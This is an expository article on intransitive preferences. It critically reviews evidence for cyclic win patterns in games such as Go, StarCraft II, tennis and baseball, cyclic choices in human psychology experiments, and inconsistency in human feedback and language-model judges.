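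Another option is to decompose the raw margins, 2p − 1. The cyclic share is then 71% for the Go programs and 87% for A, B and C. But raw margins produce a remainder even when Elo is exactly right. If instead A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% and A beats C 98.8%, the log-odds are additive, but the raw margins have a cyclic share of 6%. The margin between A and C cannot be the sum of the other two, because no margin can exceed 1.

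The scale can change the ranking as well. Suppose player 1 beats player 2 60% of the time and player 3 80%, while player 2 beats player 3 99%. Player 1 wins slightly more games in total, so it ranks first on raw margins, as it would under Elo with a balanced schedule. Player 2 ranks well ahead on log-odds, because the difference between 80% and 99% against player 3 counts for far more than the result between players 1 and 2.

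Changing the scale never changes which option is the favourite in a pair, so a table that contains a cycle on one scale also contains one on the other, though its cyclic share differs between the two.

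## How much cyclic structure competitive games contain

Three strong Go programs form a cycle in the results that Balduzzi and colleagues took from the tables published with AlphaGo. Those results cover seven versions of AlphaGo and its rival Zen. One version of AlphaGo in the cycle uses a value network, which estimates who is winning from the board position, and another uses a policy network, which suggests moves.

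| Pairing | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo, one plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version over policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version over Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen over value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Adding the plane to Elo reduces the typical error across the table of eight programs from about 11 percentage points to under 5.

Multidimensional Elo was bound to improve the fit somewhat, because it uses three numbers per program, 24 in all, to describe just 28 pairings, and the comparison used the same win rates that both models had been fitted to. The cycle does not depend on either model, but the evidence for it is only as strong as the evidence for its least certain matchup. A 60% record needs roughly 100 games before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Eight programs, seven of them closely related, also provide little evidence of how common cycles are among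 Go players in general.

### StarCraft II, Dota 2 and tennis

A stricter test is to predict unseen matches, as Chen and Joachims did in 2016 with their blade-chest model. The model picked the winner about 5 percentage points more often than Bradley-Terry in StarCraft II, a two-player real-time strategy game. It did almost no better than Bradley-Terry in professional tennis or in Dota 2, a battle game for teams of five.

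Lee and Chen found the same contrast ten years later with their convex method. They fitted and tuned it on 70% of the matches and tested it on the rest.

| | StarCraft II | Men's tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 1,958 | 723 |
| Pairs that had met at least once | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Most matches between any one pair | 30 | 23 |
| Winners predicted by Bradley-Terry | 71.3% | 65.8% |
| Winners predicted by Lee and Chen's method | 76.6% | 65.2% |

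The two datasets are about equally sparse. The average StarCraft player had faced about 37 opponents and the average tennis player about 46, so a shortage of data does not explain why only StarCraft showed a gain.

Lee and Chen estimate that 70% of the 1.25 billion groups of three StarCraft players violate strong transitivity, but these cannot all be cycles. Among 1,958 players with no exact ties, at most about 25% of groups can be cycles. In any group that is not a cycle, exactly one player beats both others, so the number of such groups depends only on how many opponents each player beats. There are fewest non-cyclic groups when each player beats about half of the others, and even then they make up about three quarters of all groups.

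The 70% violation rate is also less striking than it sounds, because a table of random numbers would produce 75%. A quarter of the groups of three players in such a table would be cycles, and in two thirds of the rest, the largest margin would not be between the best player and the worst. The count also ignores the size of each violation, so forecasts of 50.2% and 50.1% in the wrong order count as much as a large violation. Most of the forecasts are for pairs who never met, and the method pulls such forecasts towards 50%.

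The same pull complicates the comparison with Bradley-Terry, which Lee and Chen seem to have fitted without it. A player with a short record can then get an extreme score, so a model that avoids extremes will tend to predict better whether or not there are cycles. For StarCraft, their method's logarithmic loss was 11% lower than Bradley-Terry's, and some of that difference may have come from avoiding extremes rather than from modeling cycles.

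The limit on the nuclear norm may have hurt the method in tennis, because it restricts the ranking as well as the cycles. Under the limit that Lee and Chen's tuning selected for tennis, the players' ratings could have a standard deviation of at most 37 Elo points, even if the model represented no cycles. The corresponding maximum for StarCraft is about 259. The tennis forecasts must therefore have been close to 50%, which could explain why their logarithmic loss was 3% higher than Bradley-Terry's. A fairer test would limit only the cyclic part and leave the ratings unconstrained.

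### Regular opponents in chess and StarCraft II

Bertrand and colleagues tried to reduce noise by keeping only pairs of players who had played each other many times. Their chess data came from Lichess, an online chess site, and included 4.7 million games played between August 2019 and May 2020, each between a player rated above 2400 and one rated above 2200. Their StarCraft II data included 1.7 million tournament games. For both chess and StarCraft II, they fitted a single plane and checked whether its points surrounded the origin.

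The chess plane was fully transitive when limited to pairs who had played more than 80 games, and close to transitive when the cutoff was 60 or 70. The StarCraft plane was less transitive, even when limited to pairs with more than 200 games. Sampling error is a poor explanation for this difference, because it is smaller for a 200-game record (about 3.5 percentage points) than for an 80-game one (about 5.6).

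The chess result may be partly due to missing pairs, because raising the threshold removes pairs as well as noise, and a table with few closed loops left is easy to fit with a ranking. The difference in time periods is another reason for caution. The chess games span ten months, but two professionals who have played 200 tournament games against each other have probably done so over several years, during which one may have overtaken the other.

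The three StarCraft studies also provide narrower evidence than their number suggests. Bertrand et al. and Lee and Chen both took their matches from Aligulac, a website that records professional results. Lee and Chen describe Chen and Joachims's data as similar to their own but from a different period.

### Baseball, one season at a time

Spearing and colleagues report the largest relative gain, in American League baseball from 2010 to 2018. Their model gives each team a skill score, then adjusts each pair's log-odds by one of a few shared amounts, the number of which is estimated from the data. For 2018, a single amount was most likely, so each pair's log-odds were raised by that amount, lowered by it or left unchanged.

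They fitted each season separately. In each of 100 repetitions, they fitted the model to a random 70% of the season's games and tested it on the rest. The figures below show how far each model's logarithmic loss was below that of a coin flip, so higher figures are better.

| | Average of nine seasons | Worst season (2015) | Best season (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.046 |
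| Blade-chest | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.048 |
| Majority vote | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.051 |
| Spearing and colleagues | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.073 |

Over the nine seasons, their model's gain was 2.8 times Bradley-Terry's, roughly the difference between always knowing a 65% favourite and always knowing a 59% one.

This is a surprisingly large effect. For Bradley-Terry to lose by that much, its forecasts must typically be about 12 percentage points away from the true probabilities. The teams were evenly matched in 2015, and the Bradley-Terry scores of two teams typically differed by only about 0.25 in log-odds. The effects specific to each pair would have to be about twice as large, so who was playing whom would have mattered far more than how good the teams were. The result deserves an independent check, particularly since blade-chest and majority vote, which can also represent cycles, barely improved on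 Bradley-Terry.

The gain also doesn't measure cycles directly. Spearing and colleagues use "intransitivity" for any departure from the Bradley-Terry log-odds, including those that leave the ranking intact. Their main example from 2018 is Baltimore, which won 11 of its 19 games against the higher-ranked Tampa Bay. They estimate that Baltimore's log-odds of beating Tampa Bay were 0.78 higher than expected from the two teams' overall records (95% interval 0.36 to 1.22). This is good evidence that Baltimore did unusually well in this pairing, but weak evidence that it was the favourite, since a team with an even chance in each game would win at least 11 of 19 about a third of the time.

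### The spinning-top hypothesis

StarCraft and chess might both contain many cycles among some players and few among others. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that games people enjoy share a shape that is narrow at the bottom, wide in the middle and narrow at the top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of cyclic structure. Very few strategies lose to everything and very few are close to perfect, but many different strategies are mediocre, each with its own weaknesses.

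The width of a game can be measured by sorting its strategies into layers. The first layer contains every strategy used in the game's equilibrium mixture, which is a random choice among strategies, weighted so that no single strategy beats the mixture more than half the time. If several mixtures qualify, the most evenly spread one is used. Removing the first layer and finding the equilibrium mixture of the remaining strategies gives the second, and the process repeats until no strategies are left. If the game has no cycles or ties, every layer contains one strategy.

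Suppose we add two moves to rock, paper, scissors: dynamite, which beats all three, and a feather, which loses to everything. Dynamite forms the first layer, rock, paper and scissors form the second, and the feather forms the third. The layers have sizes 1, 3 and 1, so the game is a small spinning top, widest in the middle.

Czarnecki and colleagues applied this method to small versions of Go, Hex and Quoridor, to Connect Four, and to tic-tac-toe and a version of it in which completing a line loses. For each game, they built about 1,000 agents from standard search programs, varying how far ahead the agents looked and making some try to lose. They also analysed 900 StarCraft II agents from the AlphaStar league. All these games had the expected shape. Colonel Blotto did not, since its layers kept growing as the players got stronger. A strong Blotto player has to be unpredictable about where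 the coins go, so the best play mixes many strategies.

The width also affected training. In one experiment, a population started with the weakest agents, and each step replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that could beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling, while populations above a certain size reached the strongest agent in almost every game. The same happens in the five-option example. A population of one keeps cycling, as in self-play, but if the population holds all three throws, only dynamite beats it on average, and the cycle ends. In the disc game, which has no equivalent of dynamite, no population was large enough to end the cycle.

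Some games can also be proved to contain enormous cycles. Go players could use their opening moves to place stones in a pattern that encodes their strategy's identity number. Each player would then look up the two numbers in a table of which strategy is supposed to win, and the designated loser would resign. Because the table can contain any cycle, Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. They also prove that 47 tic-tac-toe strategies can realise any table of wins, draws and losses. But they acknowledge that nobody plays like this, and the proof doesn't show how often real players form cycles.

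The experiments have a related weakness. Many of the agents are copies of one program with different random seeds, and a program that reaches the limit of its search chooses its next move at random. When two equally strong copies meet, the winner may be the one whose seed produced better moves. Three such copies can easily form a cycle, but the cycle would disappear if each copy drew new random numbers for every game. Programs that search deeply depend less on chance, so these cycles would become rarer among the strongest programs even if playing style had no effect.

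Chance results generally enlarge the layers. When Czarnecki and colleagues added random noise to cycle-free tables generated from Elo ratings, the layers grew considerably. They also warn that the StarCraft table reflects how AlphaStar was trained. AlphaStar's early agents look as if they were trying to lose because they never learned to defend themselves against the later agents, which had all trained to beat them.

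A game can have a wide middle and still be transitive overall. Bertrand and colleagues fitted planes to the same tables and found that the strongest plane was transitive for Go and AlphaStar. They then hid a fifth of the entries and predicted them from the rest. Their planes improved on Elo most clearly for Blotto and a simplified form of poker, two games that Czarnecki and colleagues class as lacking the spinning-top shape. For tables of pure noise, adding planes made the predictions worse.

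### Human chess and Xiangqi by rating

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human games, using more than a billion records from Lichess and an older chess server. They divided the rating scale into bins and treated each bin as one player, so an entry in their table gives the average result of, say, players rated around 1500 against players rated around 1600. They then calculated the layers and counted the three-way cycles through each bin. Both measures peaked between ratings of 1300 and 1700 in every year from 2013 to 2020. *JiangJun* (2023), which presents a program for Xiangqi (Chinese chess), reports the same pattern for human Xiangqi players, also using binned ratings.

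Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that this explains why many chess players get stuck in that range, where they meet many different styles and need an answer to each. The researchers recommend learning a wider variety of openings.

The method makes this hard to conclude. Each bin contains thousands of players whose different styles largely average out, so a cycle between bins is not a cycle between styles. Neighbouring bins are also nearly equal in strength by construction. If two bins are 10 Elo points apart, the higher one has an expected score of 51.4%, and about 3,000 games are needed to be reasonably sure that it will come out ahead. With fewer games, many neighbouring bins will appear in the wrong order and form cycles by chance.

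At very high and very low ratings, however, the method removes cycles. Few players have these ratings, so pairs of bins with no games between them are most common there. Sanjaya and colleagues filled these gaps with the results Elo predicts, which are always transitive. Together with noise in the middle, this could produce a spinning-top shape even if chess had no cycles. Lichess also gives newcomers a rating of 1500, so many players would be in that range even if none got stuck there.

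### From cycles of strategies to cycles of players

Strategies form cycles in a game like StarCraft because designers give each type of unit some opponents it beats and others it loses to, so that no single army is always best. Plans for the whole game also form a cycle, which players call rush, boom and turtle. An early attack (a rush) beats an opponent who has spent everything on economic growth (a boom). Growth beats heavy defence (a turtle) because the growing player eventually has far more resources, and heavy defence beats the early attack.

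A cycle of strategies produces a cycle of players only if the players specialise. Suppose three strategies form a cycle in which each beats the next 75% of the time. If three players each always use a different one, each player also beats the next 75% of the time. If each instead uses a different favourite 60% of the time and the other two strategies 20% each, that win rate drops to 54%. If all three players mix the strategies equally, it falls to 50% and the cycle disappears. Players who scout their opponent and change strategy during the game can also weaken the cycle.

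Dota 2's characters counter one another by design, but the two teams take turns choosing characters before each match and can respond to each other's choices. Cycles among characters may therefore not become cycles among teams, which would fit the lack of any gain in Chen and Joachims's test. StarCraft professionals, by contrast, usually play the same one of the game's three races for years, so a player who struggles against one race carries that weakness into many matches.

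Lee and Chen offer a similar explanation for tennis. Changing a racket alters a match much less than changing an army does, and professional opponents quickly find and exploit a weakness. Players with a serious weakness may never reach the top level. Lee and Chen expect more intransitivity at lower levels, where someone with a strong serve and poor groundstrokes might trouble one opponent but not another. This would match the way the spinning top narrows toward its tip, but it remains untested.

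The schedule may also make cycles in tennis harder to detect. Tournaments seed their best players, which keeps them apart in the early rounds and produces many one-sided matches. Suppose a player's style adds 0.4 to the log-odds of beating a particular opponent. In an otherwise even match, this raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60%. For a player who is already an 88% favourite, the chance rises only to 92%, and an equally large disadvantage would lower it to 83%. The favourite is the same in all three cases, so including the effect in a model would not help it predict more winners. Similar accuracy for two models therefore does not rule out real effects of style.

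### Pooled years and changing form

Changes in players' form can produce a cycle in the records even if none existed at any one time. Suppose A, B and C are active for three years, but each pair meets in only one of them. In the first year, A is in better form than B and wins 75% of their games. In the second, B does the same against C, and in the third, C does the same against A. A simple ranking fits each year perfectly, but the pooled results form a cycle, like rock-paper-scissors with 75% win rates.

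Testing on held-out matches does not solve this if the matches are held out at random. For each test match, the model has then already seen matches between the same two players from the same year. In this example, Bradley-Terry would predict 50% of the winners and a disc game 75%, even though there is no cycle to discover. In a fourth year, the disc game would still predict from old form, and its advantage could vanish.

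Several of the studies above are open to this objection. Lee and Chen say their model ignores time, and they do not say whether their test matches came later than the others. Their StarCraft data cover only one version of the game, Heart of the Swarm, which limits the problem. But the developer adjusted the strengths of the three races while that version was current, and any adjustment could turn a favourable pairing into an unfavourable one.

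The tennis result is some evidence against the objection. The richer model gained nothing on those matches, even though they span 2000 to 2018, long enough for generations of players to rise and decline. If pooling years were enough to create a large apparent gain, tennis should have shown one. But the very tight limit on the tennis model weakens this argument, because it may have prevented the model from picking up either changes in form or real cycles.

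Spearing and colleagues fit each baseball season separately, which rules out changes from one year to the next but not changes within a season. Baseball teams usually play each other on several consecutive days, so a random split puts some games from the same series in the training data and others in the test data. If a team was missing an important player that week, a model with a separate adjustment for each pair could partly learn this from the training games and use it to predict the test games. Spearing and colleagues also left out home advantage, although home and away games were close to balanced within most pairs.

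Predicting later matches from earlier ones avoids this problem. Tang and colleagues compared models this way, and the one with cycles did worse than Elo on tennis and only slightly better on Hearthstone. But Elo has an advantage in such a test because its ratings follow changes in form. The equivalent test for StarCraft II would let each player's score change over time, fit the model to one year's matches, and check whether adding planes still improves forecasts for the next year.

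## Where intransitive human preferences come from and how well they are documented

Human preferences can form a cycle in two ways. A group may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even though every member ranks the three consistently, or a single person's choices may form the same cycle. Simple arithmetic is enough to prove that group cycles can occur, but their frequency is less clear. Psychologists still disagree about whether individuals have stable cyclic preferences.

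### Consistent people, cyclic majorities

The Marquis de Condorcet described the group cycle in 1785. Suppose three people rank three options as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cara | C | A | B |

In Condorcet's paradox, a group's pooled preferences form a cycle even though each member's preferences are consistent. For example, suppose Ann and Cara prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cara prefer C to A. Every majority is two to one, so the pooled results look like rock-paper-scissors with 67% win rates.

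If everyone in a group has a fixed ranking, the three majorities in a cycle of this kind can average at most 66.7%. Each person can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three percentages can add up to no more than 200%. If 75% of a large group backed each statement, some members must have made cyclic choices.

For a cycle to form, each option also has to be some group member's last choice, as in the table. If B were nobody's last choice, everyone who prefers A to B would have to rank C last, so a majority for A over B would also be a majority for A over C, and the cycle could not form. Diners choosing between mild, medium and hot curry might be an example, if nobody likes medium least. Shared scales like this one make cycles rarer than they would be if people ranked things at random. Cycles still occur, though. In 2001 Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard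 published a case from a poll of Danish voters about their preferred prime minister.

### One person with several criteria

A single person can choose in a circle by following a rule that seems reasonable for each pair. Suppose someone is choosing between three pairs of headphones:

| | Price | Sound quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $50 | 5 |
| Middle | $60 | 7 |
| Top | $70 | 9 |

The buyer takes the pair with better sound if the prices differ by less than $15, and the cheaper pair otherwise. The buyer therefore chooses Middle over Basic, Top over Middle, and Basic over Top.

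The cycle depends on both the threshold and the second criterion. A buyer who cared only about price, and ignored small differences, would be indifferent between neighbouring options, like the person who cannot taste one extra gram of sugar. A buyer who also cares about sound quality prefers the more expensive pair. Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, lists multiple criteria and imperfect discrimination among the conditions that produce intransitivity, and argues that intransitivity must be common because those conditions are common.

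Several criteria can be enough even without a threshold. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose, two at a time, between three imaginary marriage partners:

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

Partner X is better than Y on intelligence and wealth, Y is better than Z on intelligence and looks, and Z is better than X on looks and wealth. A student who always picks the partner who is better on more criteria will therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, as in the majority-vote model of Makhijani and Ugander. Seventeen of the 62 students chose in this cycle, and none chose in the opposite one.

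The class as a whole also had cyclic preferences, favoring X over Y by 39 to 23, Y over Z by 57 to 5, and Z over X by 33 to 29. This group cycle depended on the 17 students whose individual preferences were cyclic, so it was not Condorcet's paradox. The other 45 students collectively ranked the options Y, X, Z, with Y beating X by 23 to 22, X beating Z by 29 to 16, and Y beating Z by 40 to 5.

The experiment's weakness is that each student judged each pair only once. If no student had a settled view and each answered at random, with probabilities matching the percentages for the whole class, about 19 students would have chosen in the circle that May predicted and about one in the opposite circle. That much wavering seems unlikely, but one answer per question can't rule it out.

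### Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky dealt with this problem in 1969 by asking the same people the same questions many times. The main experiment used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 (29%) | $5.00 |
| b | 8/24 (33%) | $4.75 |
| c | 9/24 (38%) | $4.50 |
| d | 10/24 (42%) | $4.25 |
| e | 11/24 (46%) | $4.00 |

Participants saw each gamble's chance of winning drawn as a sector of a wheel. The sectors for neighbouring gambles look almost the same, so a participant might take the larger prize, choosing a over b, b over c, and so on. The difference in the chance of winning between a and e is obvious, so the same participant might choose e over a. This participant follows the same rule as the headphone buyer, with the chance of winning in place of the price.

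Eight students each chose from all ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles in between so that they would not repeat remembered answers. Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time, and tested whether these preferences satisfied weak stochastic transitivity. Several students violated it, and Tversky concluded that individuals can be intransitive. However, Tversky had picked the eight from 18 volunteers because they had seemed prone to this pattern in a preliminary session, so the experiment could at best show that some people have intransitive preferences.

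Researchers have also disputed the statistics for decades. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), recount that Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 with a more suitable test and found that only one of the violations remained significant. In 2005 Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson compared several models with a Bayesian method, and their results again supported Tversky. The 1985 reanalysis had little effect on the wider literature. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper in the previous 20 years, and fewer than 25 of the reanalysis.

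### Changing one's mind

Regenwetter and colleagues also argue that Tversky tested the wrong condition. They imagine a professor who teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays, and who always meets a student at the closer of two suggested places. From nearest to farthest, the places are the alumni centre, library and coffee shop on Mondays; the library, coffee shop and alumni centre on Wednesdays; and the coffee shop, alumni centre and library on Fridays. Over a term, the professor chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time.

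This is Condorcet's paradox, with one person's rankings on different occasions in place of different voters' rankings. The professor's choices violate weak stochastic transitivity even though the professor ranks the places consistently by distance on every occasion. A violation therefore does not prove that anyone has cyclic preferences.

Regenwetter and colleagues instead test a mixture model, in which every choice follows some ranking but the ranking may change from one choice to the next. The limit for groups then applies to a single person's choices over time:

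P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

This has to hold for every three options and in both directions around the circle, which makes 20 conditions for five gambles. With up to five options, these conditions are enough to guarantee that some mixture of rankings fits the choice probabilities exactly.

The new test is stricter than the old one in some cases. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70% satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. But they choose C over A 30% of the time, so the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which exceeds the limit of 2.

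Most of the classic evidence passes the new test. In Tversky's main experiment, six of the eight students exceeded the limit somewhere, but Regenwetter and colleagues count only one of these violations as statistically significant (another is right at the 5% threshold). They also analysed 107 sets of answers pooled across people, including May's. Twelve exceeded the limit, four of them significantly, and chance alone could account for about that many. In May's class the three percentages add up to 208%, which is 8 points over the limit and well within chance for 62 students.

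They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students whom they had not screened. Each student made 818 choices across three sets of gambles. One set was Tversky's with the prizes adjusted for inflation, another had equal expected winnings of $8.80 to make the trade-offs harder, and a third offered non-cash prizes such as about 40 movie rentals. As in the original, each pair came up 20 times. Only one student violated the mixture model significantly, in both cash sets.

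Their data also show why counting cycles is misleading. A few cycles that always run in the same direction are better evidence of intransitive preferences than many accidental ones. One student's answers to the equal-value gambles contained 49 cycles in 200 groups of three, about as many as coin flips would produce, but the mixture model fitted those answers perfectly. The student with the significant violations had only 29 cycles with Tversky's gambles.

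The same test found more intransitivity in birds than in people. Four of 12 birds in a 2001 experiment violated the model significantly, while none of the five people in another study with many repetitions did.

### What the mixture test can miss

A person can pass this test and still have cyclic preferences. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but picks the wrong option by mistake 35% of the time. Each preferred option then wins 65% of the choices, for a total of 195%, just within the limit. Or suppose someone has cyclic preferences one day in five and follows a ranking picked at random on the other days. Each preferred option then wins 60% of the time, for a total of 180%, which is also within the limit.

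Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture containing intransitive preferences might fit the same data, but they favour the simpler explanation. They estimate that, with 20 repetitions per pair, their test would detect about 77% of violations drawn at random from all possible ones. The test could be much less sensitive to mild violations.

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum raised a related objection in a 2011 reply. The percentages for each pair do not record which answers a person gave together. If someone answers the same three questions twice in a session and chooses in the same circle both times, wavering between rankings becomes a less convincing explanation, but the percentages do not show that the circle was repeated. Birnbaum also doubted that a person's successive answers are independent, as the test assumes. The disagreement is largely about method, because Birnbaum's own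 experiments with gambles like Tversky's also found few people with stable cycles. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober likewise concluded in 2014 that most people's choices in such experiments fit some transitive model, although no single model fits everyone.

Other gambles may be better at producing cycles. In 2018 David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna tested sets of lotteries that work like Efron's dice. For example, suppose each of these lotteries has three equally likely payouts:

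| Lottery | Payouts |
|---|---|
| X | $15, $15, $3 |
| Y | $10, $10, $10 |
| Z | $27, $5, $5 |

Lottery X pays more than lottery Y two times in three, Y pays more than lottery Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Anyone who chooses the lottery that is likelier to pay more will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Butler and Pogrebna reported cycles in the predicted direction. The result suggests that some individuals have cyclic preferences, but only for options the experimenters designed to produce them, so it is a poor guide to how common cycles are in everyday choices.

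These experiments attract attention partly because of the money-pump argument that cyclic preferences are irrational. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who owns C, should be willing to pay a cent to exchange it for B, another cent to exchange B for A, and a third to exchange A for C. They end up with C again, three cents poorer, and a trader could repeat the process. The main objection is that someone with these preferences need not accept the whole series of trades, because a person who can see where the trades lead can refuse the first one. Klimenko adds that a preference between two options does not determine what to choose when all three are available. A person could then take the option with the best average result against the others and stop trading.

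### Rankings of sushi, films and candidates

In 2016 Chen and Joachims tested their blade-chest model on larger datasets, which covered everyday preferences about sushi, films and jokes as well as peer grades and election ballots. It did only slightly better than Bradley-Terry on these, whereas it had a clear advantage in StarCraft II.

One reason Chen and Joachims give is how people expressed these preferences. Where they ranked the items, no individual could express a cycle. The headphone buyer, if asked for a ranked list, has to give up one of the three pairwise preferences, and a researcher who later splits the list into pairs will find no cycle. Ratings also rule out cycles, because each item gets a single score.

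Any cycle in such data must therefore come from combining different people's rankings, so the majorities in it cannot average more than 66.7%. This leaves little for a richer model to gain. In a three-way cycle at that limit, a pairwise function that picks the majority's favourite in each pair would predict 66.7% of choices, while the best ranking would predict 55.6%. Most real cycles would be weaker, and including groups of options with no cycle would reduce the average advantage further.

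Majority cycles occur in these datasets. Rajkumar and colleagues examined 114 tables of real preferences and found that 38 did not fit in a single plane. Exact ties aside, a table fails to fit only if it contains a three-way cycle, so at least a third of the tables had one. But the largest tables had 23 options, which form 1,771 groups of three, and a few near ties are enough to produce a cycle by chance.

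### Human feedback on language models

Claims that human feedback on language models is intransitive are much easier to find than measurements of it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, cites earlier work in calling human preferences "often intransitive". Its method corrects or down-weights cyclic labels that contradict a trusted reward model. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. There seems to be no published figure for how often people's judgements of three answers to the same prompt form a cycle.

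The usual ways of collecting feedback make such a figure hard to obtain. Most answers appear in only one comparison, so the data contain no sets of three answers that were all compared with one another. When people do see more answers, they often rank them, as OpenAI's labelers did in 2022 with four to nine answers at a time. As in the sushi example, ranking makes it impossible to record a cycle in one person's preferences.

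Even very large datasets can be uninformative about intransitivity. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. At most about 50,000 of them come from people who compared two answers directly. The rest come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher score despite having had less time to collect votes. Within a single discussion, preferences taken from scores can never form a cycle, even if the voters' own preferences do.

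The datasets that researchers use to test cyclic preference models also don't fill the gap in evidence for intransitive human preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* both construct their cycles by judging different pairs on different criteria, such as honesty for one pair and helpfulness for the next.

In the absence of measurements, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) calculates how likely cycles would be under various assumptions. It assumes that each labeler has a strict ranking, so every cycle in its results is a group cycle. Three answers can be ranked in six ways, and about 6% of the ways to divide a population among those rankings produce a majority cycle. Cycles would actually occur at that rate only if every division were equally likely, and there is no particular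 reason to think so.

Their main result is that if at least three labelers each rank n answers at random, the probability of finding no cycle anywhere shrinks exponentially as n grows. With three labelers, any three given answers form a cycle with probability 1/18. If the n answers are divided into separate groups of three, the groups are independent, so the probability that none of them forms a cycle is 17/18 raised to the power of the number of groups.

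| Answers | Separate groups of three | Probability of at least one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5.6% |
| 30 | 10 | at least 43% |
| 100 | 33 | at least 85% |
| 300 | 100 | at least 99.7% |

The true probabilities for 30 or more answers are higher, because cycles can also form among answers from different groups.

Liu and colleagues extend the result to a model in which some answers are better than others, since labelers do not rank answers at random. Each answer has a weight, and a labeler builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each next answer from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight. As long as the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability of at least one cycle still approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

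That conclusion goes further than this model supports. Under the model, the probability that a randomly chosen labeler prefers one answer to another follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the weights as strengths. The population the labelers come from therefore has no cycles, and a reward model could describe its preferences exactly. The cycles appear because a small panel reflects the population imperfectly. With three answers whose weights are 3, 2 and 1, a panel of three labelers produces a majority cycle 3.3% of the time, and this figure falls towards zero as the panel grows. The theorem fixes the number of labelers while the number of answers grows, so more and more pairs are too close for the panel to rank reliably.

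The result is still relevant in practice, because few prompts get a large panel of labelers. But it requires only one cycle among the answers, and that cycle might involve three poor answers that no developer would want the model to give. Real populations could also have cyclic preferences of a kind that this model excludes. If a third of users value brevity most, a third accuracy and a third friendliness, their rankings could match those of Ann, Ben and Cara, and more labelers would only make the cycle clearer.

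Researchers could measure intransitivity directly by taking three answers to the same prompt and having people compare all three pairs, at separate times and without ranking them. With majorities of 60%, about 100 judgements of each pair would make chance an unlikely explanation for a cycle. If the same people judged all three pairs more than once, the results could also show whether the cycle came from disagreement between people or from individuals whose own choices form a cycle.

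### Cycles in the verdicts of model judges

Developers often have one language model judge the answers of others. Researchers have measured cycles in these judgments directly, because a model can judge every pair cheaply. The results are evidence about the judging models, not about people, even though developers use the models as a substitute for human opinion.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare all three pairs of answers from three models to each prompt in AlpacaEval, a standard test. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the verdicts. They repeated this for four sets of three models, some close in quality and some far apart. Jahan and colleagues similarly measured cycles for three other judges on long answers.

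| Judge | Intransitive verdicts | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |

A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce cycles 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance. For more than 96% of prompts, reversing the order of the answers in each pair changed at least one of its three verdicts. All these judges are now well behind the best models, and stronger judges usually produce fewer cycles, so today's rates may be lower.

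GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even on prompts where none of its verdicts depended on the order, so order effects do not explain all of them. Its cycle rate was highest when all three models were of similar quality. *ELSPR* (2025), which proposes a way to remove inconsistent judgements from a judge's training data, attributes such cycles to differences too small for the judge to notice and to conflicting criteria. The headphone buyer's cycle has much the same causes.

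A lower cycle rate does not always mean a better judge. Xu and colleagues found that asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to the order of the answers but increased the number of cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that step-by-step reasoning made pairwise verdicts more accurate but also more intransitive.

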